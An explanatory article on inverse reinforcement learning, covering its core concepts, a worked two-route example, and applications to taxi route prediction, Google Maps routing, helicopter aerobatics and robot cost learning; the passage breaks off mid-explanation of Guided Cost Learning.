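# Inferring reward functions from human behaviour: the tasks it has been applied to and how far it can extend

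## What it means to infer a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what someone wants from a record of what they did. Ordinary reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, starts from a reward function, which gives each situation and action a number, with higher numbers for those that are more wanted. A program then searches by trial and error for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL starts from the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

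In *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, Adams, Cody and Beling (2022) trace the problem to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who posed it in 1998 without offering an algorithm. Researchers have since tried the idea on taxi routes, helicopter flight, walking in crowds, consumer purchases, medical decisions and the movements of animals. These tasks look different, but the same few concepts recur in all of them, and those concepts can be introduced with a case small enough to check by hand.

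### A drive to work as a Markov decision process

A driver who goes from home to an office every morning chooses a road at each junction. The standard model of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP), which describes a series of choices using states, actions, transition dynamics and a reward function. A state is a situation the driver can be in, here a junction. An action is something she can do there, such as turning left. The transition dynamics are the probabilities that an action in one state leads to each possible next state. On a dry road, a left turn almost always leads to the street on the left, but for a pilot in gusty wind, the outcome of an action is much less certain. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on what happened earlier.

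A policy is a rule that says which action to take, or with what probability, in each state. To rank policies we need to add up rewards over time, and most versions of the model count later rewards for somewhat less. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey that sets IRL beside a much older line of work in economics, write the value of a policy as the expected sum

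r₀ + βr₁ + β²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and β a discount factor between 0 and 1. Solving an MDP means finding the policy with the highest value from every state.

A separate reward for every street in a city would leave far too many unknowns. Most early work therefore describes each state or action by a few features, measured properties such as travel time or the number of hills, and makes the reward a weighted sum of them. In the notation of Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*,

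R(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + w₂φ₂(s, a) + … + wₖφₖ(s, a)

where each φ is a feature and each w a weight. The unknown reward function has now shrunk to a short list of weights. There is a second benefit. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the value of a policy is the same weighted sum of the total features that the policy can expect to collect. Two policies that collect the same minutes and the same hills on average have the same value, whatever the weights are.

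### The inverse problem

A demonstration is a recorded sequence of situations and the actions a person (or animal) took in them. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) posed the inverse problem as finding the missing reward function of a Markov decision process (MDP), given the rest of the MDP and observed behaviour that is assumed to be optimal.

Inferring a reward function from behaviour can serve two purposes. One is to explain behaviour by finding out what a natural system is optimising; lecture slides from McGill University (2024) mention foraging bees and singing birds as examples. The other is to build agents that act well by learning from a skilled performer, which is useful because for many tasks nobody can write the reward function down. The reward for chess is easy to write (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw), but the reward for merging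 onto a crowded motorway is not. Arora and Doshi try a hand-written function that rewards the merging car for matching the speed of the car beside it, and observe that it leaves out keeping a safe distance, which would need another term and more tuning. Parr (2024), in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, illustrates the difficulty by asking students what they are optimising when they ride a bicycle.

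Ng and Russell began with the easiest version, in which the number of states is finite and the analyst knows the demonstrator's whole policy. Call the action that the policy picks in each state a₁. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, a plain-language account of the paper, gives the condition that a reward function must meet for this policy to be optimal:

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0, for every other action a

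R is the list of rewards, one per state, γ is the discount factor (β above), and P₁ and Pₐ are tables of transition probabilities under action a₁ and an alternative action a. The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the value of each state if the demonstrator keeps following the policy. The condition therefore requires the chosen action to lead, on average, to next states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to.

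Many reward functions can make the same observed behaviour optimal. A reward of zero everywhere always does, since every action is then equally good. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy, and they chose among the candidates by favouring reward functions that make the chosen action better than the next-best one by a wide margin. They also favoured small rewards, which tends to leave most states at zero. With these additions, the search becomes a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. A second algorithm extended the method to very large state spaces by writing the reward as a weighted sum of features. A third used only recorded trips, so the analyst no longer needed to know the full policy. It repeatedly found weights under which the demonstrations scored better than every policy generated so far, then computed the best policy for those weights and added it to the set for comparison.

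The tie-breakers are reasonable, but they are the analyst's preferences and carry no information about the demonstrator. How much this matters depends on the purpose. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that an algorithm of this kind can perform close to the expert's level, judged by the expert's own unknown reward function, even if it never recovers that function. This is because a learner that collects the same features as the expert gets the same value under any weights. That is enough for someone who only wants a competent helicopter, but not for someone who wants to know what the pilot cares about. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) made the same distinction between learning a policy from an expert and wanting the reward for its own sake, and they proposed computing a probability for each candidate reward function instead of choosing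 one.

### Why not just copy the driver?

The obvious alternative is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to copy demonstrated actions without inferring a reward function. It is ordinary supervised learning, with the situation as input and the action as output. It needs no model of the transition dynamics and does not assume that the demonstrator is competent. It is also usually faster, because an IRL algorithm typically has to solve an MDP repeatedly while it adjusts the reward.

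Cloning can fail even when the environment stays the same. The training data cover the states the expert visited, so a small error takes the cloned policy to states where it has seen fewer examples and errs more, and the errors compound, as the course notes *Inverse RL* explain. Cloning has a larger weakness when the environment changes. If roadworks slow down the driver's usual route, a cloned policy would still take it. With a reward function that includes her dislike of delay, a planner can use the new travel times to find the route she would now want. This is the argument for transfer, which means using an inferred reward function where the transition dynamics or situations differ from those observed. Ng and Russell called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

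Experiments support that claim only with qualifications. Adams and colleagues describe a 2013 comparison by Piot, Geist and Pietquin between policies computed from an inferred reward and policies learned directly. When the true reward was complicated and the dynamics stayed fixed, estimating the reward made performance worse because it introduced further errors. When the reward was simple, or when the experimenters disturbed the dynamics, IRL performed clearly better. In later work, the same researchers found that IRL could also do better with complicated rewards, given a good representation of the reward and the dynamics. Inferring a reward is therefore worth the extra effort mainly for someone who expects conditions to change or who wants the reward itself.

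A reward function can also be learned without demonstrations, from preference comparisons, in which a person judges which of two behaviours or texts is better. People can often recognise good performance that they could never produce. The Gradient gives the example of a simulated body that runs. Anyone can see whether it runs properly, but almost nobody could specify the sequence of joint movements. In a comparison, the experimenter knows exactly which two options the person considered. A demonstration is potentially much more informative because it reflects a choice among everything the person could have done, but the analyst has to supply the list of alternatives and can get it wrong.

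### Softmax choice

Real drivers do not take the same route every day. If the model insists on strict optimality, a driver who sometimes takes the hill and sometimes avoids it must be exactly indifferent between the two, which throws away the information in how often she does each. Most current methods assume softmax choice instead: the driver chooses better actions more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of their value. For a choice among whole routes the formula is

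P(route) = exp(R(route)) / Z

where R(route) is the total reward along the route and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all available routes, which makes the probabilities add up to one. With only two routes, dividing one probability by the other and taking the logarithm gives

log(P(A) / P(B)) = R(A) − R(B)

The left-hand side is the log-odds. When two routes have equal reward, the driver splits her trips evenly. A reward difference of 1 gives a split of 73% to 27%, a difference of 2 gives 88% to 12%, and a difference of 3 gives 95% to 5%. Adding the same amount to every route's reward doesn't change the split, because it depends only on the differences.

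Two explanations of why people would choose like this lead to the same formula. In the first, the driver makes mistakes, but makes worse ones less often. In the second, which Rawat and Rust describe as the economists' solution, she always takes the best option, but her choices look random to the analyst because she knows things the analyst does not, such as an errand she has to run or a radio report about traffic. If these hidden influences follow a particular bell-like distribution, the result is exactly softmax, which economists call the logit model. The data alone will not usually show which explanation is true, but the difference matters a good deal when deciding how to help her. An assistant should help her avoid real mistakes, but it would be a nuisance if it treated her errands as mistakes too.

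### Maximum entropy IRL, step by step

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues developed the most widely used algorithm built on this assumption in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), to model the routes of Pittsburgh taxi drivers. They kept the requirement that the model's average features match those of the demonstrations. Many probability distributions over routes meet this requirement, and some of them favour particular routes for no reason in the data. So they chose the distribution with the highest entropy, which favours some routes over others only as far as the match requires. This distribution is a softmax over whole routes, and the weights that produce it also make the demonstrated trips most probable.

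The algorithm finds the weights by repeated correction.

1. Start with any weights, for instance all zero.
2. Solve for the policy under the current reward. Work backwards from the destination, and for each road add up exp(R) over all the ways of finishing the trip from there. The probability of taking a road at a junction is its share of the total. Listing every route separately would be hopeless, since their number grows exponentially with the length of the trip, but the backward sweep reuses each sum.
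3. Compute the features that this policy can expect. Start at the origin and push the probabilities forward through the network, which gives the expected number of visits to each road. Multiply by the road's features and add up.
4. Subtract these expected features from the average features of the demonstrations.
5. Move each weight a little way in the direction of the difference. If the real trips contain fewer hills than the model's trips, the reward for a hill goes down.
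6. Go back to step 2, and stop when the differences have vanished.

When actions have certain outcomes, the fit has no local peaks where the procedure could stop short of the best weights. When outcomes are uncertain, Ziebart and colleagues used an approximation that assumes chance has only a limited effect on behaviour. This assumption is easier to accept for a road map than for a gamble. Step 2 takes the most computation because it solves the whole decision problem again for every small change in the weights.

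Applying softmax to whole routes can give different probabilities from applying it at each junction using the value of the best continuation. Ziebart and colleagues show this with three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch of road. Softmax over routes gives each a probability of one third. Softmax at each junction splits the first choice evenly and then splits the shared branch again, so the separate route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. The junction method also gives different probabilities for the return trip, even though the driver's preferences are the same. The backward sweep avoids this because it counts all the continuations that follow each road, not just the best one.

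### One hill and four minutes

The driver now has a choice of two routes. Route A takes 10 minutes and has no hill, while Route B takes 8 minutes and has one hill. She picks A on 73% of her trips.

It is convenient to write the weights as costs, so that a route's reward is minus the minute weight times its minutes, minus the hill weight times its hills. The log-odds of A over B are log(0.73/0.27), which is about 1. Under softmax this must equal the difference in reward:

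(hill weight) − 2 × (minute weight) = 1

That is one equation with two unknowns, so many pairs of weights satisfy it. The table lists four of them, and its last column gives each pair's prediction if roadworks add four minutes to route A.

| Minute weight | Hill weight | Share of trips on A | Share on A after roadworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.2 | 73% | 93% |
| 0 | 1 | 73% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 73% | 27% |
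| 1 | 3 | 73% | 5% |

All four fit the record perfectly, and they describe very different people. The driver in the top row likes being in the car, and the delay draws her to route A. The next one is indifferent to time. The other two dislike delay, and would mostly switch to the hill. Identifiability is the name for the property missing here: the observed behaviour should be consistent with only one reward function. (Later mathematical work shows how general the problem is.)

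Maximum entropy IRL has the same problem. With all weights starting at zero, the model splits its trips evenly, averaging 9 minutes and 0.5 hills. The driver averages 9.46 minutes and 0.27 hills. Because her trips are longer and flatter, the first correction gives minutes a positive weight and hills a negative one. Every later correction goes in the same direction, and the procedure converges to the weights in the top row of the table. These weights match the driver's feature averages exactly, but they imply that she enjoys delay.

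A second choice lets us find both weights. On another errand she has two flat routes, of 12 and 10 minutes, and picks the shorter one 73% of the time. The routes differ only in time, so twice the minute weight equals 1 and the minute weight is 0.5. Substituting this into the first equation gives a hill weight of 2, so for her one hill counts against a route as much as four extra minutes.

The algorithm reaches the same answer slightly indirectly. Suppose the record contains equally many trips of each kind. With both weights at zero, the model's trips average 10 minutes. The driver's do too, because her long detours around the hill cancel out her preference for the shorter flat route. The first correction therefore leaves the minute weight alone and only raises the penalty on hills. The model then avoids the hill more often, which makes its trips longer than hers on average, so the next correction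 starts to penalise minutes. The weights settle at 0.5 and 2.

The inference depended on variation in the situations. A thousand more trips between A and B would have made the 73% figure more precise but left the four rows of the table unchanged.

The ratio of the weights is more reliable than their size, because softmax cannot distinguish stronger preferences from more consistent choices. If the driver had the same tastes but chose more consistently, both estimated weights would be larger, but avoiding a hill would still be worth four extra minutes.

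### Three things to ask of any application

The inferred reward depends on what the researchers recorded. Arora and Doshi's formal definition of IRL allows the assumption that the analyst observes every state and action perfectly, but few real records come close to that. Suppose the driver takes route A on some days because she drops a child at school along the way. A location log shows the route but not the child, so an analyst fitting a reward to the log will mistake the school run for a dislike of hills. This is one form of misspecification, a mismatch between the assumed model of the demonstrator and how the demonstrator chooses.

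In early work, researchers chose the features by hand. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondruska and Posner, 2015) replaced the weighted sum with a neural network, which can combine its inputs in ways nobody specified in advance but still can't use information missing from them. Suppose we leave hills out of the example and fit only the minute weight to both choices. Her trips and the model's trips both average 10 minutes at zero weight, so the algorithm stops at its starting point. The fitted reward then implies that she doesn't care about time at all, and nothing in the fit reveals the error, because the one remaining feature matches perfectly.

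Researchers usually test an inferred reward by computing a policy from it and comparing that policy with the demonstrator's choices. Outside simulations the true reward is unknown, and even where it is known, comparing the numbers directly is misleading because doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* raises two objections to judging a reward by the policy it produces. The policy may do badly because the planner failed to optimise a good reward, not because the reward is bad. And a good result covers only the test environment, since the same reward may produce very different behaviour in a slightly different one. In the table above, for example, all four rows would get the same score on any number of held-out trips between A and B. Telling them apart would require recording what the driver does once the roadworks begin.

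## Route choice: from Pittsburgh taxis to Google Maps

Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh have thousands of routes to choose from, compared with two for the driver in the worked example. Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS traces from 25 Yellow Cab drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. They had to turn these traces into demonstrations before they could fit a reward to them.

IRL learns from decisions, but a GPS trace records only positions, so the researchers first matched the positions to roads. They used a particle filter, which simulates many vehicles on the road network and concentrates on those that best fit the readings. They then split the traces into trips wherever a taxi had stopped for long enough. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) acknowledge in *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, a second paper on the same drivers, that a stop to let out a passenger can look just like a long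 red light. The researchers discarded roughly 30% of about 13,000 trips as too short, too circular or too noisy. For the first paper, they fitted the reward to a fifth of the rest and kept 7,403 trips for testing.

Their MDP had over 300,000 states, one for each road segment, and over 900,000 actions, one for each move from a segment to the next. They described a route by 22 features, which counted its miles on each class of road, at each speed level and with each number of lanes, and its turns of each kind. The fitted weights set a penalty for each feature, which the researchers converted into seconds of driving. One was a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds for every segment, which counts against routes made up of many short roads.

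### What "nearly 80%" counts

In the original paper, the Pittsburgh model's predicted routes and the real ones had an average of 78.79% of their distance in common. Only 52.98% of test trips matched the prediction over at least 90% of their distance. Rawat and Rust write that the model correctly predicted nearly 80% of paths in a holdout sample, but the original paper doesn't support this.

| Method | Average distance shared | Trips matched over at least 90% of distance |
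|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Softmax at each junction | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy IRL | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The fastest-route baseline learns nothing from the drivers and assumes that everyone minimises travel time. It predicts 72% of the distance correctly, and learned preferences add about six percentage points, or ten on the stricter measure. Maximum margin planning looks for weights under which the real trips score better than the alternatives by a margin, so it works poorly when drivers are inconsistent.

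The gap between the last two rows is small, considering how strange the predictions of junction-by-junction softmax can be. The two models differ more in the probability they assigned to the trips that drivers took. The average log probability was −6.85 for maximum entropy IRL and −7.91 for junction-by-junction softmax, so the typical real trip was almost three times as probable under maximum entropy IRL.

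Some of the remaining error comes from information missing from the features. For the second paper, the researchers asked 21 students which of seven routes they would take between two familiar places. No route got more than eight votes in any of six situations, such as rush hour or fresh snow. Only six students chose the same route in every situation. The researchers therefore added features for the time of day and the day of the week, and used traffic reports collected every 15 minutes to add features for accidents, congestion and closures. They also gave every road segment its own feature to account for qualities that nobody had recorded.

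With these additions, the shared distance rose to 82.6%, and the proportion of trips matched over 90% of their distance rose to 61.0%. The researchers had also increased the training data from 20% to 80% of the trips, so the improvement can't be credited to the new features alone.

The model did better on single turns, getting 93.2% right, compared with 46.4% for random guessing. But errors accumulate over a whole route. If each of ten turns had an independent 93.2% chance of being right, the model would get all ten right only 49% of the time.

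### Guessing the destination

A model that predicts the route from the destination can also run backwards, using Bayes' rule, to predict the destination from the start of a route:

P(destination | trip so far) ∝ P(destination) × Z(here) / Z(start)

P(destination) is how popular the destination is, and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all routes to it, either from the driver's current position or from where she started. The ratio of the first sum to the second rises when the trip so far has brought her closer to the destination, as measured by what she cares about in a route.

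Suppose two equally popular places lie ten minutes west and ten minutes east of the start, with one sensible route to each. After the driver goes west for four minutes, the western place is six minutes away and the eastern one fourteen. If each minute of driving lowers the reward by 0.5, as it did for the driver in the last section, the ratio is exp(−3)/exp(−5) for the western place and exp(−7)/exp(−5) for the eastern one. The western place is now about 55 times as likely as the eastern one to be the destination.

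Ziebart and colleagues first tried predicting drivers' destinations from a set of five known places around the city. The second paper made the task harder by not giving the model a full list of possible destinations, and measured the distance between the predicted and actual destinations. The average error was 6.7 km after 10% of a trip, 5.0 km after 40%, and 3.3 km after 90%. The main comparison was with Predestination, an earlier system that divides the map into squares and assumes that people cross them efficiently. Its best version was off by 7.7 km after 10% of the trip, but was slightly more accurate than the IRL model after 60%. The learned preferences therefore helped most early in the trip. Taxi drivers' destinations are also hard to predict because they visit many more places than commuters do.

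### One reward for every destination

Route choice suits IRL unusually well. The map provides the transition dynamics, which are nearly deterministic, and GPS devices record large numbers of demonstrations. The same reward function can also be used for every destination, because changing the destination only changes where the penalties stop accumulating, while the penalty for a left turn or a mile of motorway stays the same.

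The turn predictions in *Navigate Like a Cabbie* show how much this sharing matters. One comparison method predicted the turn that drivers had most often taken at the same junction on the way to the same part of the map. It was right 85.8% of the time when the whole map counted as one destination. Dividing the map into four million squares specified the driver's destination much more precisely, but accuracy fell to 59.3% because most combinations of junction and destination had few or no past trips to copy. Maximum entropy IRL used the exact destination and still reached 91.0%, even without the traffic and time features.

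The assumption behind the sharing may be wrong, however, because a driver could prefer main roads at the start of a trip and stop caring about them near the end. In *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling*, Zhao and Liang (2022) therefore let the reward of each move also depend on the destination. They used six days of GPS data from Shanghai taxis in April 2015, limited to taxis carrying passengers in an area with 712 road links. They dropped trips of fewer than 15 links, because around 80% of those followed the shortest path and every model predicted them about equally well. This left 24,470 of the harder trips.

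Zhao and Liang used adversarial IRL, which trains a reward network to distinguish real trips from generated ones and a policy network to make the generated trips harder to distinguish. This avoids solving the whole decision problem again after each change to the reward. Its predictions were clearly better than those of the standard models in transport research, which weigh features linearly, even for destinations missing from the training data. It also slightly outperformed behaviour cloning and a method that imitates trips without recovering a reward. Unlike cloning, it was not erratic when trained on only 100 trips.

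Without the destination information, the policy could get stuck driving in loops and never arrive. But this information included the length of the shortest path to the destination and the number of turns along it, both of which a route planner had computed beforehand. A reward that depends on such features partly describes how to get there, and it is harder to interpret as a preference than the penalty for a turn is.

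### Fitting the world's roads into a computer

The largest of these studies, *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023), returned to a reward that is the same for every destination. It modelled the world's road network as an MDP with about 200 million states. At this size, a shared reward is almost necessary. If each segment has three exits, a table of rewards needs 600 million entries, while a table of policies, with a separate column for each destination, needs about 10¹⁷. A shared reward also lets Google compute the rewards once, store them, and answer each request with an ordinary search for the best path.

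The demonstrations were trips taken over a two-week period by people who had navigation running on their phones. The researchers used 110 million trips for training and 10 million for validation. An average car trip was 9.7 km long and crossed about 100 road segments. Since the app was already guiding these drivers, their trips probably reflect Google's earlier recommendations as well as their own preferences.

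Two measures made the network manageable. The first was to divide the world into regions and train a separate reward model, called an expert, on the trips in each. The experts can train in parallel. They did worse outside their own regions, which suggests that routing preferences differ from place to place, although the quality of the map data may differ too.

The second was graph compression. The computer stores the network as a table with a row for each segment and a column for each possible exit, so one junction with many exits adds a column that is empty for almost every other segment. The researchers split such junctions into several smaller ones, which narrows the table without changing the routes. They also merged any segment that had only one exit into the next segment, since the driver has nothing to decide. In a test area, compression cut the number of nodes from 124,402 to 84,944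 and made training 2.7 times as fast, with almost no effect on accuracy. Merging is exact if the reward is a weighted sum of features and approximate if it is a neural network.

### Receding Horizon Inverse Planning

Maximum entropy IRL was still slow at this scale, and sometimes unstable. To see how instability can arise, suppose every junction offers two onward roads, each with a reward of −c. Each extra step doubles the number of possible routes and multiplies the weight of each one by exp(−c). If c is below 0.69, the number of routes grows faster than their weights shrink. The total weight Z is then infinite, and the model puts its probability on routes that never end. Barnes and colleagues prove a general version of this condition, and saw large spikes in the training error when rewards came close to zero.

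Their algorithm, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning (RHIP), uses softmax choice only for the next H steps. For each demonstration it does the following.

1. Compute the best total reward from every segment to the destination, with a standard shortest-path algorithm.
2. Run H rounds of the backward sweep from maximum entropy IRL. Each round brings in the alternatives one step further ahead.
3. Starting from points along the real trip, choose roads by softmax for H steps, then follow the single best path to the destination.
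4. Compare the roads this produces with the ones the driver took, and adjust the reward to reduce the difference.

Three older algorithms are special cases of this one. With H = 0 there is no softmax, so the model driver always takes the best path, and the algorithm becomes maximum margin planning (if we count the margin as part of the reward). With H = 1 the driver chooses the next road by softmax and then takes the best path from there. This is the Bayesian IRL of Ramachandran and Amir, and it gives the odd 50/25/25 split among three equally good routes. With H = ∞ the softmax covers whole routes, which is maximum entropy IRL.

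In the experiments, setting H = 10 gave the most accurate routes and made training 70% faster than with maximum entropy IRL. The researchers suggest that people may plan similarly, weighing nearby options in detail and approximating the rest. The idea is appealing, but the difference in accuracy is very weak evidence about how people think.

### Where the improvement came from

Training the global RHIP model took 1.4 GPU-years. The researchers compared it with the fastest route and with a hand-tuned system that adds penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. Worldwide, the fastest route matched the driver's route exactly 38.9% of the time, compared with 42.8% for the hand-tuned system and 49.6% for RHIP.

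The paper's abstract describes the result as a 16–24% improvement "at a global scale". The 16% is the relative gain for driving, or almost seven percentage points. The 24% is the relative gain for mopeds and other two-wheelers, and it comes from nine test cities because the researchers had no worldwide data for these vehicles.

The system still failed to match about half of all car trips. An exact match is a strict test for a trip of 100 segments, and average overlap (the segments that both routes use, as a share of those that either uses) was 72%. Exact matches have an overlap of 100%, so the missed trips must have averaged about 45%, and many of them were not close. A perfect score is impossible in any case, because the system gives the same answer to everyone who makes the same trip. In the student survey, even a system given everyone's votes could have satisfied only eight of the 21 people.

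The comparison between IRL methods covers only the nine test cities, because training on the whole world took too much computation to repeat. The table shows exact-match accuracy for driving in those cities, where the hand-tuned system scored 42.7%. The columns are planning methods and the rows are kinds of reward function.

| Reward function | Maximum margin (H = 0) | Bayesian IRL (H = 1) | Maximum entropy (H = ∞) | RHIP |
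|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of features | 42.4% | 45.2% | 45.2% | 45.5% |
| Neural network | 42.4% | 46.2% | 45.4% | 46.3% |
| One parameter per road segment | 48.5% | 49.0% | 49.2% | 49.3% |
| Neural network plus one parameter per segment | 46.8% | 49.9% | 50.1% | 50.3% |

RHIP's best result is only 0.23 percentage points above maximum entropy IRL's best, a relative gain of about 0.4%. The p-value is 0.051, and for the corresponding gain on two-wheelers it is 0.122. The researchers call both gains significant, although neither meets the usual 0.05 threshold. They point out that their test is conservative because they scored every method on the same trips. RHIP's main advantage over maximum entropy IRL is that it trains faster.

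The differences between rows are much larger. Giving every road segment its own parameter, about 360 million parameters, raises RHIP from 42.7% to 49.3% without any neural network, which is most of the total improvement. But these parameters don't explain why drivers like or avoid a road, and they are useless for new roads.

Per-segment rewards can also poorly estimate how likely drivers are to make each choice. In the same cities, the per-segment reward alone picked the exact route more often than the neural network alone, but it gave the real trips far lower probabilities, with an average log probability of about −27 against −3.6 for the network. Adding the neural network to the per-segment parameters raised the average to −2.9.

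In August 2026, Rawat and Rust still described the Google Maps study as the largest published application of IRL they knew of. Outsiders can't repeat it because Google cannot release the trip data for privacy reasons.

### The gate in Nottingham

A per-segment parameter can end up correcting an error in the map data, as it did for one road in Nottingham. The road has a gate across it, so the map data listed it as private property and gave it a high penalty. But the gate is never closed, and drivers go through it because the alternative is a long, narrow detour. During training, the road's parameter became a large positive reward that cancelled out the mistaken penalty, and the system began to recommend the road.

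The parameter corrects an error in the map and does not reflect a preference among Nottingham drivers for going through gates. It improves the recommendations only as long as the error remains. If someone fixed the map and left the parameter alone, the road's reward would be too high, and the system could send drivers out of their way to use it.

Barnes and colleagues found more cases like the gate when they looked up the segments with the largest parameters in other regions. Plastic posts had blocked a road in Spokane that the map showed as open, and a road in Syracuse is sometimes closed. Finding such errors is useful to a mapping company, but it means that the most extreme numbers in the reward function are the least reliable guide to what drivers value. The researchers say that their model will have learned some rewards that do not reflect what users want.

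### From predicting routes to explaining them

A neural network is harder to interpret than a list of weights for 22 road features. *Analyzing sequential activity and travel decisions with interpretable deep inverse reinforcement learning* (2025) addresses this problem in a broader task, where people choose their activities as well as their trips. It notes that earlier researchers had used learned weights to explain when people depart and how pedestrians cross the road.

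Activities are harder to model than routes. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of this research, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) point out that the destination must now be explained too, and that the state has to include the time, the money left and what the rest of the household has planned. A model that predicts the next road well may therefore predict poorly how long someone will stay at the shops.

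Planners usually want to predict the effects of a change, such as a new toll or a closed bridge. A reward that reproduces today's trips may mispredict those effects, as with the roadworks in the worked example. Tran and colleagues find that there is still limited evidence from real interventions and from applying a learned reward to another road network.

Planners could not answer some of these questions even with a perfectly accurate reward. If a bridge closes and thousands of drivers switch to the same alternative, that road slows down and some of them will switch again. The MDP for a single driver treats travel times as given, so planners also need a model of how drivers affect one another through congestion.

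## Robot control: flying helicopters, placing dishes and pouring

In route choice, researchers can get the transition dynamics from a road map. In robot control, they have no comparable description of how a helicopter responds to its controls when it is upside down, or of how a plate behaves when it touches a dish rack. A robot's positions and speeds also vary continuously, so an algorithm can't sweep through a list of states as it can with road segments. A robot that acts on a bad reward function can also break things, whereas a bad prediction about a taxi's route harms nobody.

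### Weights that were unsafe to fly

In a well-known early attempt to use IRL on a physical machine, an expert pilot at Stanford demonstrated aerobatics with a radio-controlled helicopter. *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight* (Abbeel, Coates and colleagues, 2006) reported the first autonomous flips and rolls at low speed, and the first autonomous "funnels", in which the helicopter flies sideways around a circle with its nose or tail pointing at the centre.

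The helicopter's reward function was a weighted sum of 24 features, including squared deviations from the target position, speed and orientation; the size of the control inputs; and how sharply those inputs changed from one moment to the next. The weights determine trade-offs such as how much the helicopter may drift in exchange for smoother control.

To find the weights, the researchers recorded the pilot and used Abbeel and Ng's 2004 algorithm. The algorithm proposes new weights each round, and the resulting policies gradually get closer to the expert's. But the intermediate weights often produced unsafe policies, which do no harm in a simulator but can crash a real helicopter.

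The researchers therefore set the weights by hand, raising or lowering those for the features on which the helicopter differed most from the pilot. For the flip, they took about an hour to find weights that worked in simulation. The real helicopter then oscillated, which it never did when the pilot flew it, so they increased the penalty for changing the inputs. They say this method follows the philosophy of IRL but not its strict formulation.

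In one test the helicopter flew twelve circuits of a funnel with a typical position error of 1.5 metres, which expert pilots can keep up for one or two circuits at most. This is evidence that a pilot's flight can help engineers choose a reward function, but not that an algorithm can safely infer one on its own.

### Inferring a path that nobody flew

In the 2006 experiments, the engineers had also written out the path the helicopter should follow. This is hard for aerobatics, because the helicopter has to be physically able to fly the path. In *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010) instead inferred the path from the pilot's demonstrations.

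The pilot flew each manoeuvre about ten times, and the researchers kept the five or so flights that were reasonably good. Each flight had different mistakes, so together they contained information about the path he was aiming for. Averaging them would not recover that path, because the timing varied between flights. If one flip starts half a second later than another, at some moment the helicopter will be upside down in one flight and still on its side in the other, and the average of the two positions will match neither flip.

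The researchers treated the intended path as a hidden quantity and each demonstration as a noisy, unevenly timed recording of it. Their algorithm repeats three steps.

1. Stretch or compress the timing of each demonstration until it lines up with the current estimate of the intended path.
2. Find the path that best fits all the aligned demonstrations and also obeys an approximate model of the helicopter's dynamics.
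3. Re-estimate how noisy each kind of measurement is, which determines how closely the next estimate has to follow it.

The model allows for the pilot's slow, unintended drift from his starting point. The engineers also added advice that the helicopter should stay in one place during flips and rolls, and that the loops in one of the airshows should lie in a vertical plane. The algorithm treats this advice as another noisy measurement, so it can depart from the advice where the physics requires. This approach works for mistakes that vary between demonstrations, but if the pilot leaned to the left in every flip, the algorithm would treat the lean as intended.

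The reward function was then a penalty for straying from the inferred path. The engineers chose its form and weights, and a fairly wide range of choices worked, probably because the path was already close to one the helicopter could fly. The paper distinguishes this method from IRL proper, which extracts a reward function rather than a path.

| Experiments | Taken from the pilot's flights | Supplied by the engineers |
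|---|---|---|
| 2006 | A model of the dynamics, and a standard for comparing features | The target path, the 24 features and their weights |
| 2010 | The intended path, its timing, and a more accurate model of the dynamics | The choice of good flights, the advice, and the form and weights of the penalty |

The inferred path made the most difference in the "tic-toc", in which the helicopter swings like an upside-down pendulum with its tail towards the ground. The engineers had repeatedly tried and failed to write a path for it by hand, but the helicopter flew the inferred path successfully on the first attempt. On rolls, it also strayed about half as far as in the earlier work (2.3 metres instead of 4.6). The newer system also had a better model of the dynamics, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the inferred path. The pilot agreed that the helicopter flew better than he had in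 his demonstrations.

### Guided Cost Learning, step by step

A fixed path suits an airshow, where the helicopter should do the same thing every time, but it is less useful for kitchen tasks, where the cup may have moved since the last attempt. In *Guided Cost Learning*, Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016) set out to learn a whole reward function for these tasks. Like many roboticists, they use a cost, which is a reward with its sign reversed, and call the robot's policy a controller.

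The method starts from the softmax model of maximum entropy IRL, in which the probability of a movement is proportional to exp(−cost). The difficulty is computing Z, the sum of exp(−cost) over all possible movements. On a road network, a backward sweep computes Z exactly. Nobody can do this for an arm with seven joints touching objects of unknown weight and friction, so the method estimates Z from movements that the robot has made. Because these recorded movements already reflect how the arm and the objects behave, the method needs no model of the dynamics in advance.

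The recordings are a biased sample because they show what the current controller tends to do. Importance weights correct for this by dividing each movement's contribution by the probability that the controller would make it. Suppose the only possible movements are a gentle one, for which exp(−cost) is 0.6, and a rough one, for which it is 0.2. The true Z is the sum of these values, 0.8. If the controller makes the gentle movement 90% of the time, the unweighted average is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56. With the weights, the average is 0.9 × (0.6/0.9) + 0.1 × (0.2/0.1) = 0.8.

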